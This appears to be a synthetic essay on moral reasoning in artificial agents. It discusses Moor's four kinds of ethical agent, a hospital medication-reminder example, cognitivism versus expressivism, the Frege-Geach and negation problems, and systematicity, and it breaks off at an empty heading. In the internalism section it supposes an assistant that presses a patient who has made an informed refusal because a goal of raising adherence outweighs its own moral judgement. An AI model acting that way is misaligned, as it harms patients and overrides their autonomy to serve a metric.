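# Representational requirements for moral reasoning in artificial agents

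## Moral judgement, belief and desire in machine ethics

Machine ethics, a field shared by artificial intelligence and philosophy, aims to build machines that behave acceptably towards people. It differs from computer ethics, which deals with what people do with computers. In *Machine Ethics*, an early statement of the field's aims, Anderson and Anderson (2007) call for machines that also represent ethical principles explicitly. They describe a program that drew a principle from examples of correct judgements in one narrow domain and then used it to guide its behaviour.

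That demand raises the question of what a machine must have inside it to make a moral judgement. The answer depends partly on engineering, since logic programs and neural networks store and use information differently. It also depends on what a moral judgement is, which philosophers dispute. Some take it to be a belief, which can be true or false, while others take it to be closer to a desire or a feeling of disapproval. Designers who follow these different views seem to need different machinery.

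### Moor's four kinds of machine

A standard classification comes from the philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. He counts software as well as physical robots, and his kinds run from the weakest to the strongest:

- An **ethical-impact agent** is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time.
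- An **implicit ethical agent** has ethical considerations, typically safety or security, in its very design. A cash machine checks the available funds, pays out the right amount and often limits the daily withdrawal.
- An **explicit ethical agent** identifies and processes ethical information in a variety of situations, and works out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before they act, belong here.
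- A **full ethical agent** makes ethical judgements and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (states that are about things). A normal adult human is the prime example.

Moor recommends aiming for explicit agents because he thinks full agency is too high an aim for now and implicit agency too low. He answers the objection that nothing can do ethics without consciousness by pointing out that a chess program lacks consciousness but still plays well, because it receives adequate information and processes it well. The comparison only partly answers the objection. The rules of chess define winning, so we can tell that a program has won without a theory of its mind. But whether a machine has made a moral judgement, rather than just produced the output a good judge would, may well depend on what is going on inside it.

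Moor's definition of an explicit ethical agent allows both readings. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) says such an agent will "have, or at least act as if it had," general principles that it adjusts to the situation. He adds that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree. A machine with a vast table of situations and approved responses could act as if it had principles while containing none. Moor can accept this because he adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which predicts a complex system's behaviour by treating it as a rational creature with beliefs, desires and goals, and leaves open whether it really has them. For example, people explain that a word processor corrects a spelling because it "believes" another spelling is right. This often works for predicting behaviour, but it gives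 an engineer little idea of what to build and does not settle whether anything in the machine represents an act as wrong. Representation becomes an issue under the stricter reading, in which an explicit ethical agent actually represents ethical considerations and reasons with them.

Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that Moor's weaker kinds are not agents at all and that Moor was wrong to dismiss this view. The dispute matters for praise, blame and responsibility, but less for representation, because one can ask what a device represents without first deciding whether to call it an agent. Moor's classification remains in use, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses its value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

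### The hospital case

Suppose a hospital uses a system that reminds patients to take their medication. A doctor has prescribed an antibiotic, and the patient, an adult, tells the system he won't take it. The system can accept his refusal or press him to change his mind. Anderson and Anderson chose nearly the same dilemma for their program, partly because health workers often face it and the pair expected ethicists to agree about the right answers.

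A rule such as "always respect a refusal" is too simple for this case. *When Patients Refuse Treatment* (InFocus, 2005), ethics guidance for the US veterans' health service, says practitioners must respect a refusal when the patient's capacity to decide is not in question, even if they think the decision is poor. They should not treat the refusal itself as a sign of incapacity. But the guidance does not forbid them to question the decision or try persuasion, and it mentions exploring the patient's reasons. Whether it is acceptable to press a patient therefore depends on facts such as whether he understands what will happen without the drug, whether he is in pain or afraid of something that is not a real danger, and whether a relative has pressured him.

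In a clear case, the patient understands his illness, is calm, has given his reasons for refusing the drug, and has already heard the case for it twice. Pressing him again would be wrong, and the system stops. What internal states must it have to judge that pressing him is wrong?

Stopping the reminders proves little by itself, because a counter that cuts them off after the second refusal would do the same in this case. A system with only that counter would be an implicit ethical agent, like the cash machine with its daily limit. A fluent explanation is not proof either. A language model (a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to follow instructions and act through tools) can write a sensible paragraph about this patient's autonomy. The paragraph is evidence about the model's internal states, but it does not establish which states produced the words or whether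 those states influence what the system does next.

### Content, format and attitude

A representation is an internal state that stands for something and that the system uses as standing for it. If the assistant's processor ran slightly warmer whenever a patient refused, because refusals trigger extra computation, its temperature would carry information about refusals. But the temperature would not be a representation of refusal for that system unless some part of the system used it to detect refusals.

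Discussions of machine morality often conflate a representation's content, its format and its role in the system. The content is what the representation is about, and the format is how the system stores that content. For beliefs and desires, the role is the attitude.

Content is the easiest of these to vary. The assistant may believe that the patient refused the antibiotic and also that the patient misread the dose. The system may store both beliefs as lines of text in the same file, and they differ only in what they are about. Each has *propositional* content, meaning content that can be true or false and that we report in English with a that-clause.

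The assistant can record the same belief, that the patient refused the antibiotic, in different formats. One version of the assistant writes the sentence "The patient refused the antibiotic" in its log. Another changes a single bit from 0 to 1 in a field reserved for this patient and this drug. Both records have the same content and the same role, since either one stops the system from logging a dose as taken. The first record has a sentence-like format because, unlike the bit, it has parts that the system can reuse in other sentences, such as "the patient" and "refused", and the arrangement of these parts determines what each whole sentence means.

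Real medical advisers differ in format too. A program can hold a written rule to the effect that staff should follow the preference of a patient who has the capacity to decide. *METHAD*, a design for a medical ethics adviser, instead represents such considerations as nodes in a weighted network. The node for autonomy gathers the factors that bear on it, such as whether the patient has decisional capacity, and computes

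a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Here each x is the current value of one factor, each w is the strength of that factor's connection to the node, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. The node then passes its value on, for example to a node that represents whether to follow the patient's treatment preference, and the network repeats the process over several time steps. The written rule and the network share much of their content but not all of it, because a value of 0.7 on the autonomy node has no exact counterpart in a rule that allows only yes or no. In practice, changing the format can change the content slightly, which is one reason people confuse format with content.

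An agent can hold different attitudes towards the same content, even when that content is stored in the same format. For example, a system might store the sentence "The patient takes the antibiotic tonight" as the same string in two places. It could use one copy as a forecast when planning the nursing schedule and the other as a target, sending reminders until the sentence comes true. Because the strings are identical, only what the rest of the system does with them makes one a forecast and the other a target. Beliefs and desires are in this sense *propositional attitudes*, states that an agent takes towards a propositional content.

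The distinction between attitude and format matters when someone argues from a theory of moral judgement to a design. The claim that moral judgements are beliefs is about attitude. It does not follow that a moral machine needs sentence-like representations, which is a claim about format, without some further argument about what beliefs require. Similarly, if moral judgements are desires or attitudes of disapproval, it does not follow that the machine needs drives and no representations, because desires are usually about something too. For example, a system that wants a patient to recover needs some state that stands for that recovery.

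### Belief, desire and the four positions

To believe something is to take it to be so. A desire disposes its owner to bring something about, and is one of the *conative* states, which also include goals and approving attitudes. Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by *direction of fit*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* says that beliefs have a mind-to-world direction of fit, while non-cognitive states such as desires have a world-to-mind one. A belief that doesn't match the world is mistaken and should change, whereas a desire that doesn't match the world is merely unsatisfied, and its owner has some inclination to change the world.

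If the patient tips his tablets down the sink, the assistant's forecast that he would take them tonight is now wrong, and a well-built system deletes it. The system keeps the target, however, which may lead it to send an extra reminder. Labelling a variable "goal" does not by itself make it a desire, and philosophers have proposed functional tests for when a state counts as one.

Beliefs and desires usually explain action together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes someone who judges that an antibiotic is the most effective cure for an infection but is not moved either way. She may take it if she also believes that she has the infection and either wants to be cured or judges that she ought to treat it. Moral judgements seem different from this medical belief, since people who judge an act right are ordinarily moved to do it, at least a little.

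One question is what kind of state a moral judgement is. **Cognitivism** is the view that moral judgements are beliefs and can be true or false. **Noncognitivism** is the view that they are conative states rather than beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, noncognitivists hold that moral statements do not serve to describe acts truly or falsely in any substantial sense. On a simple version of this view, to judge that pressing the patient is wrong is to disapprove of pressing him.

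The other disagreement is about the link between judgement and action. **Motivational internalism** is the view that a genuine moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation to act on it. **Motivational externalism** is the view that moral judgement motivates only with the help of a separate desire. *Metaethics* (Finlay, 2012) instead describes it as the view that moral judgement motivates only contingently. Externalists point to the *amoralist*, who judges acts right or wrong but is not moved at all by the judgement.

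The disagreement between cognitivists and noncognitivists is separate from the one between internalists and externalists, as Bromwich (2013) explains. Internalism is a claim about what must accompany a moral judgement, and it is compatible with the judgement being a belief or a conative state. Noncognitivists can easily be internalists, because they hold that to make a moral judgement is already to be in a motivating state. Cognitivists can be internalists or externalists, but those who are internalists must explain how a belief can guarantee motivation. Philosophers disagree about whether a belief can motivate without a prior desire.

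Suppose the assistant reports that pressing the patient would be wrong and then presses him anyway. An externalist can say that the judgement may be genuine and that the system lacks a desire to act on it. Internalism requires a moral judgement to carry some motivation, but other motivations can outweigh it. The system might therefore have made a real judgement that was outweighed by a stronger goal, such as raising the share of patients who take their medicine. If the system had no motivation to refrain, then by the internalist's standard its report did not express a moral judgement, however accurate the wording. Because the behaviour is the same in each case, telling the cases apart requires evidence about the system's internal states, or at least about how it would behave without the competing goal.

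### Three jobs for a moral machine

How much of this matters to a designer depends on what the machine is meant to do. Frank and Klincewicz start from the rival accounts of moral judgement and consider a machine that makes its own moral judgements, but much practical work in machine ethics has a more modest aim.

The most modest job for a machine is giving moral advice. Anderson and Anderson's MedEthEx asks a health worker about a patient's refusal of treatment, recommends accepting it or trying again, and justifies the recommendation, but the health worker decides what to do. An adviser needs accurate representations and a way to get from the facts to a recommendation. The motivation can come entirely from the person who reads the advice, so even an amoralist could give excellent advice. Moor's proposed test seems about right for this job. It compares the machine's decisions with people's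 or, better, since people disagree about ethics, checks whether its justifications hold up against those of good human decision-makers.

A system may also be designed to act within moral limits. Anderson and Anderson's second program, EthEl, reminds patients about medication and, when a patient ignores the reminder, works out when the possible harm or lost benefit is serious enough to alert an overseer. No person intervenes between its conclusion and its action, so its ethical states have to control what it does. This causal requirement does not by itself show that the machine needs desires of its own. The crude counter from the hospital case also meets the requirement, though only for the situations its designer foresaw.

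The third job is to be a moral agent in its own right. An assistant doing this job would stop pressing the patient because it had itself judged that pressing him was wrong. What the job requires depends on one's metaethical position. A cognitivist will look for a belief about wrongness, and a noncognitivist for a conative state directed against the act. An internalist of either kind will also require that the judgement necessarily give the system at least some motivation. Anyone who adds that the agent must be conscious and have free will is describing what Moor calls a full ethical agent, and needs separate arguments for those requirements. Success at this job would not entitle the machine to make the decision. Moor observes that a person may justifiably prefer to choose her next meal herself even if a robot is competent to choose it, and a patient may likewise prefer to make his own decision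 about an antibiotic.

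## Moral judgement as belief or as attitude, and what each asks of a designer

A designer could respond to the dispute over moral judgement by building whichever account is easiest to build. Frank and Klincewicz (2016) explore this strategy in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*. They see no scientific way to settle the dispute soon, and point out that research on artificial consciousness continues without an agreed theory of consciousness. They also bring in the disagreement between *moral realists*, who hold that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks, and *antirealists*, who deny this.

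Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine that detected moral facts, as a microscope reveals bacteria, is far beyond present engineering. It is more plausible to simulate how people make moral judgements, which an antirealist can accept.
2. If cognitivism is true, moral judgements are beliefs and have propositional content.
3. Sentences and other symbols can express propositional content, and the available AI techniques largely depend on processing symbols and sentences.
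4. If noncognitivism is true, moral judgements are conative states such as emotions and desires. These have a felt side, and it is difficult to say what it would take to put the feel of fear or happiness into a machine.
5. If internalism is true, the machine's judgements must also motivate it, and it is a mystery what motivation could be for a machine. Externalists ask for no such thing.
6. So the least demanding combination to build is antirealism, cognitivism and externalism.

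Frank and Klincewicz note that few philosophers hold this combination of views. *Error theory*, which holds that moral judgements are beliefs that are always false, comes close, but some classic versions are partly internalist. The nearest match they find is Richard Joyce's *fictionalism*, which holds that our moral judgements are systematically mistaken but useful enough that we should keep making them. A hospital assistant built this way would output the sentence "Pressing this patient is wrong", but the sentence would not be true and the assistant would not need any motivation to act on it.

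### Does the argument work?

The difficulty of building a moral microscope gives designers a reason to simulate human judgement, but not to accept antirealism. Frank and Klincewicz say that simulation is compatible with every metaethical position, because the simulator copies human psychology whether or not that psychology tracks moral facts. An antirealist who accepts cognitivism also need not be an error theorist or a fictionalist. A relativist can say that "pressing him is wrong" expresses a belief that is true because the speaker's own norms forbid pressing him.

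The step from beliefs to symbols confuses content with format, since a sentence can express what a machine stores in some other form. There are separate arguments, based on how thoughts combine, that beliefs need a sentence-like format, but Frank and Klincewicz do not give them. The step also applies equally well to desires, since "that nobody presses him" is as easy to write down as "that pressing him is wrong", and Frank and Klincewicz accept that conative states can have contents too.

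Their claim about available techniques described at least some of the tools of 2016. They name the programming languages PROLOG and LISP and the cognitive architectures SOAR and ACT-R, which are general frameworks for modelling human thought. Today the easiest way to make a machine produce moral sentences is to ask a language model, which computes with large arrays of numbers. So it is still plausible that a machine can produce moral sentences easily, but the reason they gave is out of date.

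The objection to noncognitivism depends on the assumption that the conative state in a moral judgement must be felt. Some noncognitivists do appeal to emotion, but R. M. Hare compared moral sentences to imperatives, and Allan Gibbard, whose theory comes up below, appeals to the acceptance of norms. Whether a desire must be felt at all is a further question. If it need not be, much of the extra difficulty that noncognitivism poses for a designer disappears.

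Externalism makes moral judgement easier to build, since a machine can then judge without being motivated to act. But it helps less with a system that has to act, because an externalist who wants the assistant to stop pressing the patient must still add something that works like a desire to avoid wrongdoing. Frank and Klincewicz call the internalist's task an order of magnitude harder than the externalist's. That seems right, if at all, only for a machine that makes judgements without acting on them.

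The pair also concede a limit on the whole strategy, which they credit to an anonymous reviewer: being easy to build never makes up for getting morality wrong. If noncognitivism is true, a machine with the right sentences but no attitudes makes no moral judgements. This matters less for what they call the weaker project, which aims to replicate some human abilities without claiming that the machine has mental states. A designer with that aim can use the easy combination for convenience, and the metaethical labels then matter little.

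### Microscopes and food critics

Klincewicz and Frank's later paper, *Making Metaethics Work for AI* (2018), considers the risks of machines that advise people on moral decisions, for instance in hospital ethics discussions or in sentencing. A realist adviser would work like the moral microscope and might report moral truths that people had missed.

Suppose an artificial moral adviser reports that staff should press patients who fully understand what they are refusing. This advice conflicts with an ordinary moral norm, and the staff have no obvious way to decide which is wrong. Chemists can run an experiment to test whether a molecule has the property a theory predicts, but comparable experiments in ethics are controversial and hard even to conceive. For Klincewicz and Frank, the most troubling possibility is that moral realism is true, that we lack a reliable method of finding moral facts,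 and that an adviser leaves its users worse off than they were without it.

They compare an antirealist adviser to an automated food critic, which issues sophisticated opinions on matters of taste. Such an adviser never claims to report moral facts, so it cannot mislead anyone about them. But the reason to build it is then unclear, since people can ignore a food critic and trust their own palate. The designers would also have to give the machine some starting values, probably their own or those of their time and place, and it would then persuade people of what they already believed. They conclude that antirealism brings fewer serious risks for now but also undermines the motive for the project, though the machine could still supply facts, such as the likely consequences of an act.

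Human bias is a problem for both designs. In a well-known experiment, people preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 of 600 lives to a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. When the experimenters described the certain option as 400 deaths, people preferred the gamble. A realist adviser built on such intuitions would present a bias as moral knowledge. Klincewicz and Frank think that there is little discernible difference between a moral belief and a moral bias on the antirealist design.

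A nurse might think that she or, preferably, a colleague should try a patient once more, while also thinking that pressing him is wrong. An adviser that pointed out this tension would be useful to her even if there are no moral facts, so the comparison with a food critic seems too quick. Klincewicz and Frank note that some antirealist advisers could contradict themselves. An antirealist can count that as a fault only if attitudes can contradict one another. The 2018 paper also makes antirealism look safer than it is, since bad advice harms a patient just as much when it isn't presented as fact.

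### The Frege–Geach problem

Suppose the assistant reasons like this:

- Pressing him is wrong.
- If pressing him is wrong, getting a colleague to press him is wrong.
- Therefore, getting a colleague to press him is wrong.

The argument is plainly valid by *modus ponens*, the rule that lets us infer Q from P and "if P then Q". A cognitivist can explain its validity in the usual way, by saying that the conclusion must be true if the premises are.

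An *expressivist*, a noncognitivist who explains what a moral sentence means by the state of mind it expresses, has more to explain. On this view, the first premise expresses disapproval of pressing him. But a doctor who sees nothing wrong with pressing him can still accept the second premise, that if it were wrong, delegating it would be no better. If "wrong" expresses disapproval in one premise and does something else in the other, the argument equivocates, like inferring that Barclays is the side of a river because it is a bank.

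Geach (1965), in *Assertion*, made the point with a father's argument. The father holds that if an act is bad, it is also bad to make a younger brother do it. He adds that it is bad to torment the cat, and concludes that it is bad to make a younger brother torment her. The argument works only if "bad" means "exactly the same at all four occurrences", yet the father isn't condemning anything when he states the conditional. Geach credited Frege with the idea that a thought can occur asserted or unasserted without changing its content. John Searle raised the same objection independently.

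This problem about language has a counterpart in machines. An assistant's only moral states might be disapproval signals attached to acts. Its designers could train it to disapprove both of pressing the patient and of getting a colleague to do it, and its answers here would be right. But it would not have inferred one from the other, and it would have no state that corresponds to accepting the conditional. If it later learned that the patient welcomes reminders and dropped the first disapproval, it would have no reason to reconsider the second.

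Hare answered that everyone faces a version of this problem, and Schroeder (2008), in *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?*, credits that answer with shaping nearly all later work. "This is green" and "this is not green" have different truth conditions, but "green" means the same in both, because "not" turns the truth conditions of the first into those of the second. Noncognitivists can likewise say that "not" and "if" turn the attitudes expressed by simple sentences into those expressed by complex ones. They must then explain which attitudes these are and why they stand in the right logical relations.

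Simon Blackburn proposed that a conditional expresses an attitude towards other attitudes. On his view, accepting the assistant's second premise means disapproving of a combination of attitudes, namely disapproving of pressing him while not disapproving of getting a colleague to do it. Anyone who accepts both premises but not the conclusion therefore has a combination of attitudes she disapproves of. A designer could imitate this with a monitor that checks the system's attitudes for forbidden combinations.

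Mark van Roojen showed that the proposal makes too many arguments valid. If we replace the conditional with "It is wrong to disapprove of pressing him and not disapprove of getting a colleague to press him", the argument is no longer valid, even though on Blackburn's account the new premise expresses the same attitude as the conditional. The new premise is a criticism of a state of mind, and it doesn't follow that delegating is wrong. Having an attitude one disapproves of is a failing, like thinking murder wrong and murdering anyway, but it is not a contradiction.

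### Gibbard's worlds and norms

In *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, Gibbard describes the state that normative assertions express, to a first approximation, as "accepting a system of norms". His fuller theory starts from pairs of a possible world, which settles all the facts, and a complete and consistent system of norms, which sorts every kind of act into the forbidden, the permitted and the required. To make a judgement is to rule out some of these pairs, and the content of the judgement is the set of pairs that remain.

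A small version of the hospital case needs only two worlds. In *u* the patient understands what he is refusing, and in *c* he is confused. Take four systems of norms, all of which permit persuading a confused patient. They differ about a patient who understands:

| Norms | Pressing him oneself | Getting a colleague to press him |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | forbidden | forbidden |
| N2 | forbidden | permitted |
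| N3 | permitted | permitted |
| N4 | permitted | forbidden |

This gives eight pairs. Let A be the content of "pressing him is wrong" and B the content of "getting a colleague to press him is wrong". Then

A = {(u, N1), (u, N2)}

B = {(u, N1), (u, N4)}

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies* sets out the rules for complex judgements. "And" takes the intersection of two sets, "or" takes their union, and "if A then B" takes the union of B with everything outside A. Here the conditional leaves every pair except (u, N2), the one on which pressing him is wrong and delegating it is fine. Someone who accepts both premises keeps only the pairs in both sets:

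A ∩ (not-A ∪ B) = {(u, N1)}

That pair is in B, so she has already ruled out everything the conclusion rules out. The same result holds for any sets A and B, because A ∩ (not-A ∪ B) = (A ∩ not-A) ∪ (A ∩ B) = A ∩ B, which lies within B.

A machine can do this easily by giving each of the eight pairs one bit, in the order (u, N1) to (u, N4) and then (c, N1) to (c, N4). A becomes 11000000, the conditional becomes 10111111, and a bitwise "and" of the two returns 10000000. The program reaches the conclusion without storing any sentence. But the method scales poorly in this form. Ten yes-or-no facts and twenty kinds of act, each forbidden, required or merely permitted, allow up to 2¹⁰ × 3²⁰ pairs, which is about 3.6 trillion. A practical system would need a more compact way to store the sets, and formulas with reusable parts are one obvious candidate.

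So a machine could reason logically over contents like Gibbard's, but it might not be reasoning over attitudes. Sinnott-Armstrong (1993), in *Some Problems for Gibbard's Norm-Expressivism*, accepts that the sets explain modus ponens as far as they go, but doubts that they make the theory expressivist. A full realist about causation could pair causal laws with non-causal facts in the same way to explain inferences about causes. A moral realist could likewise use Gibbard's pairs to represent uncertainty about which acts have the property of being wrong, so the eight bits would be the same in a machine with moral beliefs as in one with moral attitudes.

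Gibbard tells them apart by their function. To accept a norm is to be in whatever state leads someone to avow it in discussion and be governed by it in action. For the assistant, that means the bits must affect whether it asks a nurse to press the patient. Sinnott-Armstrong objects that he can conclude he is morally required to report his betting income to the tax authorities and have no motivation to report it. If acceptance requires governance, Gibbard must deny that Sinnott-Armstrong has made the judgement. If it doesn't, Gibbard's theory loses what made it expressivist. The force of the objection depends on whether a moral judgement can be genuine without motivating the person who makes it, which internalists dispute.

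Sinnott-Armstrong also asks what is wrong with inconsistent norms if truth is not the aim. Gibbard's early answer was that inconsistency puts a person outside normative discussion, but people often go on arguing with inconsistent bosses and friends. His later theory replaces norms with plans and gives a more practical answer. Schroeter and Schroeter explain in *Is Gibbard a Realist?* that someone who decides on a course of action is committed to not intending anything inconsistent with it, and that Gibbard builds on this a logic that mirrors reasoning with beliefs. This suits a machine rather well, because an assistant that plans both to send the evening reminder and not to send it cannot carry out its plan, whatever the truth about ethics.

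### The negation problem

"Not" turned out to be harder than "if". Nicholas Unwin pointed out, in *Quasi-realism, negation and the Frege-Geach problem* (1999), that there are three ways to negate a report of a moral judgement but only two ways to negate a report of a simple attitude. In the hospital case:

| Report | As simple disapproval |
|---|---|
| The assistant judges that pressing him is wrong | It disapproves of pressing him |
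| It does not judge that pressing him is wrong | It does not disapprove of pressing him |
| It judges that pressing him is not wrong | ? |
| It judges that not pressing him is wrong | It disapproves of not pressing him |

An assistant that has never considered whether pressing is acceptable and one that has considered it and found it acceptable both lack disapproval, so a single disapproval score of zero does not distinguish them. The difference matters in practice because the first should perhaps ask a nurse, while the second may go ahead.

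Schroeder proves that "pressing him is not wrong" can't express disapproval of anything, if inconsistent judgements must always be disapprovals of inconsistent things. Suppose it expresses disapproval of x. Then x must be inconsistent with pressing him. "Not pressing him is not wrong" must likewise express disapproval of some y that is inconsistent with not pressing him. So x and y are inconsistent with each other, and the two judgements should be too. But the judgements are consistent, because sometimes either course is fine.

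Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons accept that "not wrong" expresses a different attitude, one that simply conflicts with disapproval. A programmer could do the same by adding a state called "tolerate" and a rule against tolerating and disapproving of the same act. The program would run, but the rule would not explain why the two states conflict. The same difficulty arises for "and", "all" and the past tense, and for their combinations. Schroeder objects that the theory soon needs thousands of distinct attitudes. An engineer would have to write rules for each of them.

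Gibbard's sets seem to do better. Let S be the set of pairs that the assistant has not ruled out. It judges pressing wrong if all of S lies inside A, judges it not wrong if all of S lies outside A, and is undecided if S has members on both sides. A program can easily store these three conditions. The dispute is about what it is to rule out a pair. Unwin (2001) raised the problem against Gibbard's logic in *Norms and Negation*, and Schroeder (2008) argues in *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation* that Gibbard has not solved it. The worry is that the set notation represents the difference between being undecided and judging pressing permissible without explaining which attitudes make that difference.

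Schroeder's own solution adds structure inside the attitude. To judge pressing wrong is to be *for blaming for* pressing. A "not" can now go in three places, so the assistant may fail to be for blaming, be for *not* blaming, or be for blaming someone for *not* pressing. Being for blaming and being for not blaming conflict just as beliefs with contradictory contents do.

The difficulty comes when a sentence mixes morals with facts, as in "either pressing him is wrong or he is confused". To give "or" a single meaning, Schroeder has to treat ordinary beliefs, too, as states of "being for", roughly being for proceeding as if something is so. He doubts that the scheme can handle tense, modal words and quantifiers, and he counts this against expressivism. Other philosophers deny that expressivism depends on his scheme. *Moral expressivism and sentential negation* contains two alternative accounts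 of negation, and Charlow (2013), in *The problem with the Frege–Geach problem*, argues from the semantics of imperatives that some forms of expressivism escape the problem, though Gibbard's does not.

These repairs require a designer to build in a striking amount of structure. An expressivist who wants the assistant to reason about what is wrong must give it more than a bare feeling of disapproval. Its attitudes need contents that combine in roughly the way the contents of beliefs do.

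### Hybrid theories

If beliefs already handle logic well, a noncognitivist might use them to explain the logic of moral judgements. Hybrid theorists say that a moral judgement involves both a belief and a conative attitude. Most posit two states. Others posit a single state, sometimes called a "besire", and face the objection that one state cannot both change in response to evidence, as a belief should, and persist despite it, as a desire does.

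On one version, the assistant's judgement that pressing him is wrong consists of the belief that pressing him overrides an informed refusal and disapproval of overriding such refusals. When the assistant works out that getting a colleague to press him would also override the refusal, only its beliefs have to change, because it already disapproves of overriding informed refusals in general. This design is attractive because one part only has to recognise a property accurately, and the other only has to supply a standing aversion to acts that have it.

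In some hybrid theories, "wrong" refers to whatever property the speaker disapproves of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a speaker whose attitudes change halfway through an argument then also changes the meaning of "wrong", so the argument is again open to the charge of equivocation. A system that keeps learning while it runs could have this problem. Other theorists, such as Daniel Boisvert, fix both the property and the attitude for all speakers, on the model of insulting words that describe people and also express contempt for them. This avoids the equivocation, but it commits the designer to saying what property wrongness is, and wrongness obviously covers more than overriding an informed refusal.

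The comparison with insults also fails when one person reports another's opinion. Someone who uses an insulting word to report a colleague's opinion usually expresses her own contempt. But someone who says "The nurse thinks that pressing him is wrong" attributes disapproval to the nurse without expressing any herself. The assistant must be able to record the nurse's view in the patient's notes, and reason about what the nurse will do, without adopting that view.

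In *Hybrid Theories*, Silk quotes Gibbard, who once called himself a noncognitivist, accepting in 2012 that normative claims are true or false and that normative convictions count as beliefs. Since an expressivist can now say this too, a designer learns little about what to build from being told only that moral judgements are beliefs.

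## Propositional content and sentence-like format

Cognitivism and expressivism both require an assistant's moral states to have contents that combine. This requirement leaves open how the assistant must store those contents. It might hold inner sentences with reusable parts, or it might only have states that people find convenient to describe in sentences.

Describing a system's beliefs in sentences shows very little about how it represents them, since the intentional stance lets people credit a system with beliefs without settling what is inside it. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, make a similar point about connectionist models, the neural networks of their day, in which simple units pass numerical activation to one another along weighted connections. A researcher can label one unit "A and B" and connect it to another labelled "A", so that activating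 the first activates the second. The network then gets from "A and B" to "A", as a logician would, but it would run exactly as before if someone replaced the labels.

What Fodor and Pylyshyn call a *Classical* machine makes the same inference differently. It stores the expression "A and B" in memory, which literally contains the expression "A", and applies a rule that copies out that part. The same rule works for "C and D", whereas the network needs a new connection.

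### Moral claims that depend on structure

Moral claims can share nearly all their ingredients and still differ in what they imply:

| Claim | Similar ingredients, different claim |
|---|---|
| The nurse harmed the visitor | The visitor harmed the nurse |
| The doctor told him not to take the drug | The doctor did not tell him to take the drug |
| Pressing him is wrong unless he consents | Pressing him is wrong if he consents |
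| Everyone affected agreed to some plan | There is some plan to which everyone affected agreed |

The claims in the first pair differ in who owes an apology and who needs help. In the second pair, a doctor who told the patient not to take the drug made a decision, while one who did not tell him to take it may have forgotten. In the third, consent has opposite effects. In the last, the claim on the left could be true even if each person had agreed to a different plan, in which case the ward would have no unanimous consent to act on.

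A list of names cannot replace "everyone", because a duty to inform everyone affected also covers a visitor who arrives tomorrow. A system that registered only which people, acts and verdicts a report mentions would treat the two claims in each row alike, and would sometimes blame the victim.

### The systematicity argument

*Systematicity* is the property that a system able to represent "A harmed B" can also represent "B harmed A". Fodor and Pylyshyn use it to argue that thought has a sentence-like format. With their example of John and the girl he loves moved to the hospital, the argument runs:

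1. People who can think that the nurse harmed the visitor can also think that the visitor harmed the nurse. Thoughts come in such families, and this is no accident.
2. To think something is to be in a representational state, as connectionists agree.
3. The best explanation of the families is that the two representations consist of the same parts in a different arrangement.
4. So people think in sentence-like representations, a *language of thought*.
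5. Connectionist networks have no such parts. So the mind is not a connectionist network, except perhaps in the sense that such a network could be the hardware on which a Classical system runs.

An older argument started from the claim that people can in principle think indefinitely many thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn still accept that claim, but they do not rely on it because connectionists can reject the idealisation. They argue instead from systematicity, which requires only a modest number of thoughts.

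Their evidence for the first premise comes mostly from language. A tourist can memorise one page of a phrase book and know nothing of the rest, but nobody finds native speakers who can say "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". If understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, thought must be systematic too. They expect the same of animals, though they admit this is an empirical bet. An animal that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle should also be able to learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

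Salje (2019), in *Talking Our Way To Systematicity*, considers three formulations of a principle that would justify inferring systematic thought from systematic language, and concludes that we should resist the argument. The inference is even riskier for a machine, because a program that fills English templates with names produces perfectly systematic text regardless of what internal states, if any, it has that represent harm.

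A designer, however, does not need to assume that all human and animal thought is systematic. An assistant that recognised harm done by nurses but not harm done to them would be a bad moral reasoner, so systematicity can be treated as a design requirement. It is still an open question whether only sentence-like representations can meet that requirement.

That depends on the third premise. Fodor and Pylyshyn consider a rival on which the representation is a set of features, each tying a person to a role. (Linguists call the one who acts the *agent* and the one acted on the *patient*, who need not be in hospital.) The assistant could then represent the first claim in the table as {nurse-agent, harmed, visitor-patient}, and the reversed claim would have a different set. But suppose the nurse harmed the visitor and the porter helped the doctor. The set is now

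{nurse-agent, harmed, visitor-patient, porter-agent, helped, doctor-patient}

and exactly the same set results if the porter harmed the visitor and the nurse helped the doctor. It also results if the nurse harmed the doctor and the porter helped the visitor. The assistant would know that someone had done harm, but not whether to blame the nurse or the porter, or whether the victim was the visitor or the doctor. More specific features, such as "agent of harming the visitor", would remove the confusion, but the system would then need about as many basic features as a language has sentences. Nor does the scheme explain systematicity. If "nurse-agent" and "nurse-patient" have no parts, they have no more in common for the system than either has with "has a handle", so it could easily have one and lack the other.

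The parts must also keep their meaning from one sentence to another. Suppose the assistant accepts that anyone who harms another person owes them an explanation. It can apply this to both the nurse and the visitor only if "harm" contributes the same meaning each time. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this *compositionality*, and they think it holds even for "good", whose sense seems to shift with the noun. On their account, a good book answers to our interest in books and a good rest to our interest in rests, so "good" contributes the same thing to both phrases and the noun specifies the interest. A designer would have to decide whether moral uses of "good" work this way too.

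The argument is an inference to the best explanation, and in 1988 its proponents saw no other explanation. A footnote to the argument also weakens any quick use of the table above, because both sides can accept that the thought that P and Q is complex and still disagree about whether anything in the head has corresponding parts.

### Evans's generality constraint

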